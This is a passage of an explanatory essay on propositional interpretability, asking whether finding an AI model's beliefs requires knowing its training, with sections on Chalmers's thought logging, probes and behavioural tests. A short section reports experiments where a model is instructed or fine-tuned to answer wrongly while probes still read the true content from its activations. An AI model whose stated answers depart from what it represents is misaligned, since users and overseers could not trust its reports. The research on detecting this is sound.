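# Does Finding Out What an AI System Believes Require Knowing How It Was Trained?

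## Beliefs in AI systems, how training makes them, and three senses of the question

Propositional interpretability is a research programme that tries to explain artificial intelligence (AI) systems in terms of their beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence. The philosopher David Chalmers named it in January 2025. It is part of the wider field of interpretability, whose researchers try to explain in human terms what an AI system is doing. Its central notion, the propositional attitude, comes from the philosophy of mind. A propositional attitude is a state, such as belief, desire or degree of confidence, directed at a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. For example, one person may believe the proposition that it is hot outside, another may want it to be true, and a third may give it a probability of one half.

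The systems in question are mostly language models, the networks behind chatbots, and all of them come out of a long training process. An investigator can examine the finished network by itself, or can also study the data and steps that produced it. Studying the training is more work, and for many models outsiders cannot do it at all. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public knows little about how companies develop most of the advanced ones. If finding out what a model believes requires knowing how it was trained, outsiders cannot do that for many models either.

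### Believing an outcome and wanting it

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes between an AI system believing that a war has broken out and having the war as a goal. A system with the belief might reroute flights, while one with the goal might try to start the fighting. The proposition is the same in both cases, so a tool that detected only the idea of war inside the network would give the same reading for both.

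Chalmers makes a similar point about the parts of a proposition. The concepts *kill* and *humans* are active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". An interpreter therefore has to find out how the concepts combine, and then which attitude the system has to the result. Belief and desire are the best-known attitudes, but others include credence and supposition. Credence is a degree of belief, so someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks there is a one in four chance of it. In supposition, a system considers a proposition only to work out what would follow from it.

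Chalmers mostly avoids the old dispute over whether a machine can really believe anything. He allows for "generalized" propositional attitudes that do not require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. A belief is then a state that represents the world as being some way and guides what the system does.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides decent evidence that the label is useful for language models. Smolin and Wilder used three tasks: deciding which patients to test for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of survey experiments. For each of 500 cases per task, they asked a model 16 different questions, some requiring a probability and others a decision or a bet. They then tried to explain all the answers on a case with a single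 hidden number between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For highly capable models, a number inferred from one kind of answer predicted the other kind well, with a concordance index of roughly 0.8 to 0.95, where 1 means that the predictions rank every case correctly and 0.5 is chance. Weaker models did much worse. Smolin and Wilder used only the models' outputs, so it seems that at least some beliefs can be found without examining a model's internals or training. These beliefs are narrow, though, each about a single yes-or-no unknown that the experimenters had chosen in advance.

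### How training makes a model

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The activations change with every input, while the weights stay the same until somebody trains the model further.

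Training sets a network's weights, which typically start out random. In the first phase, the network only guesses the next token in existing text. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and", after which a good model should give a high probability to "sugar". The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "sugar", the loss is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred.

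After each guess, or more usually each batch of guesses, an algorithm shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write the simplest version of this step as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_t, \theta_t)$$

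where $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $z_t$ for the training text at that step, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\eta_t$ for the size of the step. Adding up the steps gives the finished weights:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta_t \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_t, \theta_t)$$

Real training uses more complicated update rules, but this one is enough to show where the dispute comes from. The finished weights are the random starting point minus a very long sum. Each term depends on the weights at that moment, so the order of the texts can matter. The finished weights reflect only the total and don't include a record of the individual terms. Someone who has only $\theta_T$ has everything that determines how the model will behave on any input, but may still be unable to work out which texts produced those weights. In principle, two quite different training histories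 could produce the same weights.

The formula has no term for belief, and no training step directly inserts the belief that Paris is the capital of France. If the finished model has that belief, it is because the belief, or something with the same function, made the next token easier to predict.

Developers call this first phase, training on prediction, pre-training. They follow it with post-training, in which they adapt the model to its intended uses. One method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen examples of good answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, something scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

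A recent case shows how complicated training can be. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes how an institute in Abu Dhabi built a family of six models and published nearly everything about them. The team pre-trained the largest, with about 375 billion weights, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, changing the mixture partway through. Next came "mid-training", the same prediction task on about 1.9 trillion tokens selected more carefully. The team then made five copies and gave each one reinforcement learning in its own domain: search, office-type knowledge work, the use of software tools, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer where appropriate. They merged the weights of the five copies into a single model, looked at what it still did badly, and fine-tuned it on demonstrations. A belief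 in the final model could come partly from any of these stages, including the separate training of any of the five copies.

The K2 Team also released 380 checkpoints across the six models. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, so a series of them lets a researcher ask a model the same question at many stages of training. A model's training history includes the full sequence of weights, which the checkpoints only sample, as well as the data, their order, the objectives and the random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements).

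Chalmers applies a distinction from the philosophy of mind to beliefs in neural networks. A person has a dispositional, or standing, belief that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep. When the same person actively judges that France has won more medals than Australia, that judgment is an occurrent belief. Chalmers suggests that a network's weights would encode standing beliefs and its activations would encode occurrent ones.

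Training changes the weights, so it directly affects standing beliefs. Active beliefs depend on both the weights and the input. A model told in its instructions that the user is called Greg may act on that for a whole conversation, even if its training text never mentioned Greg. This makes it unclear whose beliefs an investigator is trying to find. Smolin and Wilder let models reason first, then questioned several continuations of the same line of reasoning. They found that the beliefs had shifted meaningfully during the reasoning, so it sometimes makes sense to attribute a belief to one conversation rather than to the model in general. Chalmers goes further in a later talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that the thing a user talks to, with its "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", is best understood as bound to a thread of conversation rather than as the abstract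 model. All threads from one model share a training history, and each adds a short history of its own.

### From Karl to the thought log

Chalmers builds his programme on an older problem about people. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined that we know only the facts about a man called Karl as a physical system, and must "solve for the rest", which is what Karl believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson had posed a version the year before in which the interpreter may use only Karl's behaviour. Lewis also let the interpreter look inside Karl's skull, though in 1974 this was possible only in theory.

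Chalmers uses the term "computational interpretation" for working out a system's propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs and desires, from the computational facts about it and any relevant facts about its environment. This is less theoretical for AI than for humans, because investigators who have a network's weights can record every activation and try any input, which no neuroscientist can do with a human brain.

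The concrete goal he sets is thought logging. A thought-logging system would take in the facts about an AI system and put out a running list of its attitudes. His own miniature example concerns a chess program, and in slightly different words it comes to this:

- Goal: to win this game.
- Judgment, with credence 0.8: moving the queen to f8 wins.
- Goal: to move the queen to f8.
- Action: queen to f8.

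A complete log of a system's attitudes is probably impossible, because any belief arguably brings endless others with it. For example, someone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers would accept a log of only the active attitudes or only the most significant ones, or a system that an investigator could search.

Chalmers also sketches two extensions. Reason logging would show why the system holds an attitude by linking earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped form. In the chess log, it would link the goal of winning and the judgment about the queen to the goal of moving the queen. Mechanism logging would also record which parts of the network are responsible for each entry. He expects reason logging to be most useful to ordinary people and mechanism logging to be most useful to scientists.

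All this assumes some rule for getting from numbers in a network to entries in a log. Such a rule would be a psychosemantic theory, a theory of what gives a mental or computational state its content, and no one has a complete one. Chalmers sorts the main ideas into two families. On information principles, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a unit that responds to cats and little else represents cats. On use principles, a state's content depends on its later effects. If turning the unit up makes the system talk about cats or look for them, that is also a reason to say it represents cats. Chalmers reports a growing tendency to combine the two, since information works well for perception but poorly for abstractions like democracy, while use tends to allow several interpretations. He argues that with a complete theory and complete knowledge of a system's algorithmic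 state and relevant surroundings, one ought to be able to determine its attitudes.

### Where training enters the paper

Chalmers mentions training several times, nearly always in passing. Early on, his examples of what interpretability might do include explaining "how a language model learns from data". This makes the study of learning part of interpretability, though not yet part of propositional interpretability.

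The most suggestive passage is his list of the computational facts about a neural network that an interpreter is to work from: "structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs, and history". He does not explain "history". It could mean the process that produced the weights, or only what the network has processed since it was switched on, which any log over time would have to cover anyway. When he goes on to define a thought-logging system, its input is "the algorithmic facts" and perhaps some environmental ones, and he does not name history separately. His argument that thought logging is possible starts from knowledge of the system's algorithmic *state*, which sounds like something in the present. His wording therefore allows an interpreter to use facts about training, under "history" or the "relevant environmental facts", but does not require it.

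Chalmers mentions training again when he discusses the information principle. He writes that a state represents a thing when it correlates with that thing under relevant conditions, "possibly evolutionary or training conditions". On teleological theories, a state's content depends on what the state was selected or shaped to do, and he says the relevant correlations are those in the evolutionary environment "or possibly in the learning environment". On informational theories, correlations in the current environment matter more.

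A small change to the cat unit brings out how much can ride on that "possibly". Imagine that during training the unit fired for cats and nothing else, because the training pictures contained no foxes. The developers then release the model to people who mostly send it pictures of foxes, and the unit fires for those as well. Judged by its current surroundings, the unit represents something like cats-or-foxes, and its verdicts are mostly right. Judged by training conditions, it represents cats, and the model is now mostly wrong. The weights are the same on either reading. So if the theories that look to the learning environment are correct, an interpreter who knows only the finished network and its present users will write the wrong entry in the log. Chalmers does not take this step. He is surveying theories here, and he endorses none of them as a complete account. (In his replies to objections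 he does discuss content that depends on a system's surroundings, and suggests ways for interpreters to cope.)

Chalmers last mentions training when he answers the objection that language models cannot have beliefs because developers trained them only to predict words, not to say what is true. He replies that most current models are also fine-tuned in ways that reward true answers, and that even a system trained only to predict words may do best if its beliefs are generally true. In both cases, training may reward truth, if imperfectly. This gives some support to the view that the models have beliefs, but it doesn't help in finding out which beliefs they have.

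Reason logging raises a difficulty that he does not address. The links he describes run from earlier attitudes to later ones. For the chess program's decision to move its queen, all the links lie within a few moments of activity, and a logger could in principle catch them. A standing belief about Paris formed during training, perhaps months before anyone attached a logger. Either the reason for it is another belief that training had already produced, or it has no reason and simply arose from a great many sentences that mentioned Paris and France together. Those sentences are a cause of the belief, but it is doubtful that the model holds it *because of* them in the way a person holds a belief on evidence. A log would have to cover training or omit the reasons for standing beliefs.

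In the paper, Chalmers argues neither that investigators must study training nor that they can do without it. This omission is weak evidence of his view, because the paper is unfinished. He says in his first footnote that "for now this is a rough draft", written ahead of a conference talk. The text still contains notes to himself about a missing paragraph and a section he plans to add, and the conclusion is only a heading.

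### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Finding out what a model believes requires knowing how it was trained" can mean at least three things. The constitutive claim is that training history is part of what makes a state the belief it is. The evidential claim is that investigators need the training history to find out reliably what a model believes. The explanatory claim is that they need it to say why the model has a belief, even when they can identify the belief from the finished model.

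One invented example illustrates all three senses of the question. A navigation assistant built on a language model tells drivers that the Marsh Street bridge is closed and directs them to another route.

If a random number generator happened to produce a file of weights identical to the assistant's, the two models would behave alike on every input. If the constitutive claim is true, only the trained model would believe that the bridge is closed, because nothing in the other's past connects any of its states with a bridge. If the claim is false, both would believe it. The human version of this case is Swampman, a being physically identical to an ordinary person but without the history that classical teleological theories use to fix content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also covers Swampman. Because the weights are identical, no test on them can settle such a case, and settling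 it requires an argument about what content is.

Whether the evidential claim is true depends on the methods investigators have. Suppose they have only the finished assistant, and all their measurements fit two explanations equally well: it believes the bridge is closed, or it has merely learned to say so when Marsh Street comes up. If the training data would distinguish these explanations and nothing else available would, the evidential claim is true of this case. It becomes false if someone thinks of a better question to ask the assistant or builds a better tool for reading activations. The truth of the evidential claim can therefore change over time, which could hardly happen with the constitutive claim.

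The constitutive claim, that history helps to make the belief, does not imply the evidential claim, that investigators must look at the history to identify the belief. A banknote is genuine because of where it was printed, but a cashier can still tell by looking, since convincing fakes are rare. Weights that came together by luck are rarer still. If every network with a certain internal structure got it from much the same kind of training, the structure is a reliable sign of the history, and investigators can identify the belief without the training data. The evidential claim does not imply the constitutive one either. Content might depend entirely on the present weights, but if the available tools were too crude to read it from them, investigators would still need the training data, though only as evidence.

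Suppose the investigators are certain that the assistant believes the bridge is closed, and they ask why. In the training records, they find a single hoax post that other websites copied four thousand times. Nothing in the weights shows that the post was a hoax, so the explanatory claim is true here, whatever one thinks of the lucky file and however good the instruments are. This claim is the closest to what Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) mean in *Position* when they contrast asking why a model did something on a given input with asking "why did the model develop this behavior?" The source of a belief can be harder to guess than a copied hoax. As its title indicates, *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) concerns beliefs that models pick up from text expressing reactions.

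Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction between research meant to explain the learning process and research that uses changes during training to answer questions about the model itself, such as how to decide between competing accounts of a mechanism. The explanatory claim is about the first kind of research and the evidential claim is about the second, and a researcher could find one kind worthwhile and the other a waste of effort.

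The explanatory claim can fail too. Suppose there was no hoax, and the assistant believes the bridge is closed because the operator pasted this morning's road notices, which include the closure, into its instructions. The notice explains the belief, so nobody needs the training records. Training becomes relevant again if we ask why the assistant trusts road notices, so the answer depends partly on how far back the explanation is supposed to go. The notice doesn't settle whether a lucky copy of the weights, given the same notice, would also believe the bridge is closed, or whether the assistant believes the notice or is just repeating it.

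## The case that the trained model is enough

Running a language model does not involve its training data. If a hoax post led the navigation assistant to believe that the Marsh Street bridge is closed, that post can now affect the assistant's answers only through the weights it helped to set.

People who think the finished model is enough build on this fact. They can accept the explanatory claim, because why a model came to have a belief is partly a question about the past. They deny that history partly constitutes the belief (the constitutive claim) and that investigators need history to find the belief (the evidential claim). A short argument supports the first denial, while the second depends on what researchers have managed to read from finished models.

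### The screening-off argument

In probability theory, one fact screens off another if, once you know the first, the second doesn't improve your prediction. In chess, a full description of the position screens off the moves that led to it, so you don't need to know those moves to work out the best one now. The description has to include where the pieces are and a few details that depend on earlier moves, such as who may still castle. Castling is legal only if the king and rook have never moved.

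For a language model, let $\theta$ be the finished weights together with the network's design, $x$ everything the model receives as input, $y$ its output and $h$ its training history. The calculation that produces $y$ uses only $x$ and $\theta$, so

$$p(y \mid x, \theta, h) = p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

for every history that ends in $\theta$. The activations along the way also depend only on $x$ and $\theta$.

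The parameters $\theta$ determine how the model would respond to every possible input, including those nobody will ever type. This pattern of responses contains all the model's dispositions, such as the assistant's disposition to say that the bridge is closed when a driver asks, to route lorries around it, and to turn down a bet that it is open.

The causal role of an internal state consists of what causes it and how it affects other states and the output. A researcher can study this role by overwriting an activation halfway through a calculation and watching how the answer changes. The weights and the input determine the result of every such intervention, so the causal roles of a model's states are also a function of $\theta$.

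The last step is philosophical. Suppose that believing something just is having certain dispositions, or having a state with a certain causal role. Then there is some function $g$, probably a very complicated one, such that

$$\text{standing beliefs} = g(\theta), \qquad \text{active beliefs} = g(\theta, x).$$

The history $h$ does not appear on either right-hand side, so two models with the same weights have the same standing beliefs, even if one model's weights came from a random number generator.

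There is little to dispute before the last step. If the assistant keeps notes between conversations or looks things up on the web, those notes and pages belong in $x$, just as castling rights belong in the description of a chess position. If its developers keep training it, the argument applies to each version in turn. People can reasonably reject the philosophical premise, and anyone who accepts teleosemantics will. On that view, a state's content depends on what the state was selected or trained to do.

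A separate difficulty is that what a system believes may depend on its surroundings. Many philosophers hold that what "water" means depends on what the liquid in the speaker's rivers and taps actually is, which an interpreter couldn't learn by inspecting the speaker's head. Chalmers suggests two ways around this. The interpreter can take facts about the environment as additional input, or can settle for narrow content, which depends only on the system's inner state. The narrow version of a belief about water is a belief about "the clear liquid around here". He thinks interpreters would usually lose little by settling for narrow content.

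Even if we grant its premise, the argument does not refute the evidential claim. The prime factors of a thousand-digit number are a function of that number, but someone who has only the number may never find them, while the person who multiplied the primes together already knows them. A model's beliefs could be just as hard to recover from $\theta$. To refute the evidential claim, one has to show that people can compute $g$ or a decent approximation to it.

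### Lewis, interpretivism and quasi-belief

Lewis's problem about Karl looks like an early version of the same idea. If $\theta$ replaces the physical facts about Karl, the interpreter's task is to work out $g$.

Lewis still gave the past a role, though. He thought interpreters need a principle of charity, a rule for making reasonable sense of their subject. His version tells them to ascribe to Karl even the mistakes we would have made "if our evidence and training had been like his". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) quotes this line in a footnote. Read strictly, the rule lets an interpreter say very little about a lucky copy with no evidence or training behind it. So someone who argues that the trained model is enough can borrow Lewis's set-up but needs a different rule.

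Interpretivism is the view that having beliefs is a matter of being interpretable in the right way. Smolin and Wilder take their version from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. In this version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. This definition doesn't refer to the system's past, and a model's actions depend only on its weights and inputs, so an interpretivist of this kind is committed to the premise of the screening-off argument.

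Many people would not accept interpretivism, since they suspect that real belief takes more than predictable behaviour. Chalmers introduced the term "quasi-belief" to get around this dispute. A system quasi-believes that the bridge is closed if its behaviour is interpretable, under a suitable scheme, as that of something that believes it. Interpretivists define belief in the same way, but Chalmers is only stipulating what his new term means, and he leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a belief. He rejects the complaint that language models are too erratic even for quasi-beliefs, arguing that interpretation only needs a core of consistent behaviour and that current models have one.

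For quasi-belief, the constitutive claim is false by definition. The random file with the assistant's weights would have all the same quasi-beliefs as the assistant. Someone who thinks history matters can agree to this and still deny that the random file believes anything, so appealing to quasi-belief establishes less than it appears to. It may still be enough in practice. A person who wants to know whether the assistant will send an ambulance over the bridge can work with its quasi-beliefs, which predict its behaviour exactly as well as beliefs would.

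*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the everyday practice of ascribing knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, provided we understand these states in metaphysically undemanding terms. It recommends more caution about consciousness. If belief requires so little, the further claim that a believer must have the right sort of past seems to need its own argument.

### Reading propositions from activations

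The most common tool for looking inside a finished model is the probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. In an experiment that Chalmers discusses, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read the positions of black and white tiles from its activations. A probe can succeed by picking up a correlation that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the activations to represent a black tile as white. The network then chose moves that suited the altered board.

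A probe of this kind covers one proposition that the researcher chose beforehand. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built something closer to a thought log. They gave Tulu 2, a model with 13 billion weights, short texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. They then tested whether their method could recover all six propositions (for example, that Carol lives in Italy) from the activations alone.

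It works in two stages. First, separate probes for names, countries, occupations and foods check the activations at each token and report a value ("Carol", "Italy") or nothing. That yields a heap of concepts, and the method still has to work out who goes with what. Here Feng and colleagues relied on an earlier discovery that activations contain a tag as well as a meaning. For the text "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", the pattern is roughly

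$$Z_{\text{Alice}} = f(\text{Alice}) + b_E(0), \qquad Z_{\text{Laos}} = f(\text{Laos}) + b_A(0)$$

$$Z_{\text{Bob}} = f(\text{Bob}) + b_E(1), \qquad Z_{\text{Peru}} = f(\text{Peru}) + b_A(1)$$

where $f$ carries the meaning of the word and $b$ marks which person it belongs to. If a researcher swaps the tags of Alice and Bob, the model answers that Alice lives in Peru.

To locate the tags, the team blurred them until the model matched countries to people no better than chance. They then calculated which small changes to the activations would restore the right answer. Changing 50 of the 5,120 dimensions in each activation was enough to do this. The second stage pairs each country, job and food with the name whose tag matches it best.

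Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on texts made from simple English templates, then tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they also asked the model questions such as "What is the occupation of John?" They scored both methods by the Jaccard index, which is the number of propositions in both the method's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either list. If each list has six propositions and they share five, the score is 5/7, or about 0.71.

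| Text | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| English templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| English stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| English stories, after the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, after the same instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, model fine-tuned to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

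The bottom row is the most interesting for the evidential claim. Extra training had ruined the model's answers in Spanish, but its activations still carried most of the information in the stories. The probes scored 0.68, well above the 0.29 they got on ordinary Spanish stories when the team replaced the tag dimensions with random ones. They still made frequent small errors on the bottom-row texts, and got all six propositions right for only 9 per cent of them. In a separate test, the model tended to assume that people in stereotypically male jobs were men, even where this contradicted the text. The probes showed the same bias, but much less of it.

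This world is very small, with between 14 and 60 possible values for each kind of word, all listed in advance. When the text included three people, the method had trouble telling the second from the third. Chalmers calls it "highly regimented and far from open-ended", though suggestive. Later work suggests that the tags are a regular feature of how models keep track of things. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that a similar set of dimensions kept its overall structure when the researchers shuffled the text, though its exact position varied in a consistent way from one context to another.

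A bigger limitation is that Feng and colleagues recovered active beliefs about a text the model had just read. No training document told Tulu 2 that Carol lives in Italy, so it isn't surprising that they could find this belief without the training data. Most of the dispute is about standing beliefs, and for those the evidence is more mixed. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues found the middle layer that mattered most to a model's answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then adjusted that layer until the model said Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as one would expect if its belief had changed. But when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. So what the researchers found and changed was narrower than a person's belief about where the tower is.

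### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for counting an internal state as a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that the beliefs a probe attributes to a model be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why models do so well. A probe can easily meet this standard by accident. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that told true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but their statements included no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would give. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

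Coherence requires a model's beliefs to fit together. A model that gives high credence to a statement should give low credence to its negation, and rewording the statement should not change its credence. Researchers can test this without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence alone is not enough to identify beliefs, because "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent a property as "this is true".

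The uniformity requirement is that the same method of reading beliefs works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic, since a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that no investigator could use. The use requirement is that the state guides the output as a belief would. A researcher can test this by pushing an activation from the "true" side to the "false" side and checking whether the model's answers get worse.

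The standards concern only the finished model. Herrmann and Levinstein consider whether beliefs should also have to stay stable while training changes the weights, and they decline to require it, partly because most users only deal with frozen weights. But testing accuracy requires some knowledge of training, because an investigator must choose questions on which the model should have true beliefs "given its training data". For a general chatbot, it is enough to know that the model was trained on much of the internet. For a model trained on specially made text, Herrmann and Levinstein concede in a note that accuracy may be the wrong standard, and that it might be better to ask what the model could reasonably believe on its evidence. An investigator would need to know a good deal about the training to answer that.

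Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against the four standards. They probed the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, and individual attention heads, which move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering the activations along the directions the probes had found reliably changed the models' later behavior, which satisfies use. For uniformity, training the probes on varied data gave directions for truth that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support ascribing propositional attitudes to these models on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists identify a mental state by its causal role, so this conclusion relies on the same premise as the screening-off argument.

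Other recent work also finds that coherence is the weak point. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence in models' internal representations and proposes to measure how far they fall short of it. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that making a model bigger does not by itself make its beliefs more consistent, but further pre-training on code and mathematics does. This finding is about what produces consistency, but the researchers could measure consistency itself by asking the finished models multiple-choice questions.

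The problem with negations has proved easier to solve. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe work by Bürger and colleagues, who found that models represent truth along two directions, one general and one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can easily fail to separate them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that methods that allow for such complications reached 94 per cent accuracy on clearly true and clearly false statements, using a single middle layer of Llama 3 8B. The information was harder to read in later layers, so a model that gives a wrong answer may still have represented the right one. This is encouraging for the evidential claim, because researchers discovered that the probe was misleading by testing the finished model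 with different questions, then fixed the problem by examining that model more closely.

False beliefs remain hard to identify. Researchers typically train a truth probe on statements that they and the model presumably agree about. Suppose the probe then labels the claim that the Marsh Street bridge is closed as "true", but the bridge is open. Either the assistant has a false belief or the probe is wrong, and we can't tell which from the probe's output alone. Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs and leave the harder task of detecting systematically false ones for later. The test for use helps somewhat. If moving the activation to the "false" side makes the assistant send drivers over the bridge, the probe has probably found something that works as a belief.

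### When several interpretations fit

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises an older objection, from the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson, that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well. The system itself would then not determine a unique list, so a thought log would reflect the choices of whoever built the logger.

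A bet is enough to produce the problem. Say a model is offered $g$ points if a patient has kidney disease and stands to lose $l$ points otherwise. Let $p$ be its credence that the patient has the disease, and let $u$ be how much it cares about a point won compared with a point lost. If it maximises expected value, it accepts when $p\,u\,g > (1-p)\,l$, or in other words when

$$u \cdot \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{l}{g}.$$

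Its choices reveal only the product on the left. A model that is 75 per cent confident and cares equally about gains and losses has $u = 1$ and odds of 3, so the product is 3. The product is also 3 for a model that is 50 per cent confident and cares three times as much about gains as about losses. The two models will accept and refuse the same bets on this patient, whatever the stakes.

This ambiguity turns up in practice. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same decision in three equivalent forms: as a probability above which to act, as penalties for the two kinds of error, and as a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief before they would act when the decision was presented as a bet. One could call this incoherence or, as Smolin and Wilder note, risk aversion. The difference between the forms largely disappeared in the strongest models.

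Wilder, writing separately, accepts that some such latitude is unavoidable, because any behaviour makes sense if one ascribes bizarre enough beliefs and preferences. He would limit it with a normative standard, an account of what a rational agent ought to believe and do. In their experiments, he and Smolin therefore required that the model become more willing to act as its degree of belief rises. They also set the scale of belief by the probabilities the model stated when asked. With those constraints, they fitted their account on two subjects and two of the three forms of decision, then predicted choices on the third subject in the third form. For the most capable models, the predictions almost perfectly separated the cases where the model would act from those where it would not.

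A bizarre interpretation would be unlikely to do that, but a merely shifted one might. For example, a model that cares three times as much about gains in every subject would be just as predictable. The only evidence against this reading is the model's stated probabilities, which count only if the model states them straightforwardly.

An interpretivist does not necessarily need training records here, though they could conceivably help, for example by showing that the developers had rewarded the model for catching every possible case of disease. If two interpretations satisfy every constraint equally well, then on this view there is no further fact about what the model believes for the records to reveal. If one of them does worse on some constraint, some test on the finished model could in principle expose that. Training history can break the tie only if it is itself one of the constraints,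 which would require a different theory of content. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* ends with a choice between giving up interpretivism and defending stricter constraints of rationality or behaviour, and the second option does not involve the training data.

### Fragile probes and the turn to behaviour

Friedman and Duede are much more sceptical of probes, mainly because they think a probe cannot distinguish belief from similar states. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on for some purpose. A defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Accepted claims also guide behaviour, appear across subjects and have to cohere to some degree, so they could pass most of Herrmann and Levinstein's tests. Friedman and Duede argue that acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief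 is stable across contexts and responds to evidence.

There is independent evidence of fragility, though it concerns how models represent others' beliefs rather than what they believe themselves. Researchers gave Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B stories in which a character has a false belief, for example that some chocolate is still in the cupboard where he left it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that probes could read the character's belief separately from the true situation. The representation of the true situation was fairly stable, but the representation of the character's belief shifted with changes to the prompt that should not have mattered. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, also found such representations brittle, and found that targeted edits to the activations could correct a model's wrong conclusions about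 what others believe.

Friedman and Duede's remedy is to test behaviour in many more settings. They compare this to research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects in the dark through an electric field. Biologists had long studied the fish's response to signals applied to the whole body. By watching the fish catch prey, they learned that whole-body signals are mostly for communication and that prey produce much more local ones. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. They found it by observing what the fish do now, without any record of how the species evolved.

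The same approach would work on the navigation assistant. An investigator could tell it that an ambulance is waiting for the route, or that the driver is only curious. If it maintains that the bridge is closed in one case and drops the claim in the other, it was probably accepting the closure for a purpose. The investigator could also show it a photograph of traffic crossing the bridge this morning and see whether it revises the claim. Neither test requires the training data or even the weights.

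Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that stable beliefs could be found from behaviour alone, because they thought that language models do too little and that offering a model money for an honest answer is pointless when it can't be paid and may not care. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that this was too pessimistic for the most capable models, at least on yes-or-no questions. For the best models, asking once for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the model's other responses combined. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world, but they think the data do not yet settle whether the models also have stable dispositions to act.

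Friedman and Duede's proposal does include training. They list four things to vary when testing a model: the prompts, the tools it can use, how much of the earlier conversation it retains, and its weights, including the data that produced them. Someone who varies the training data makes a new model and compares its behaviour with the old one's. The comparison can be informative even if nobody knows how the old model was trained. But it requires the resources to train or fine-tune a model, whereas an outsider can vary the prompts on any public chatbot.

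## The case that what a model believes depends partly on how it was trained

The argument that the trained model is enough relies on the premise that believing something is nothing more than having certain dispositions, or being in a state with a certain causal role. People who accept the constitutive claim reject this premise because they think it doesn't explain what makes a state about one thing rather than another.

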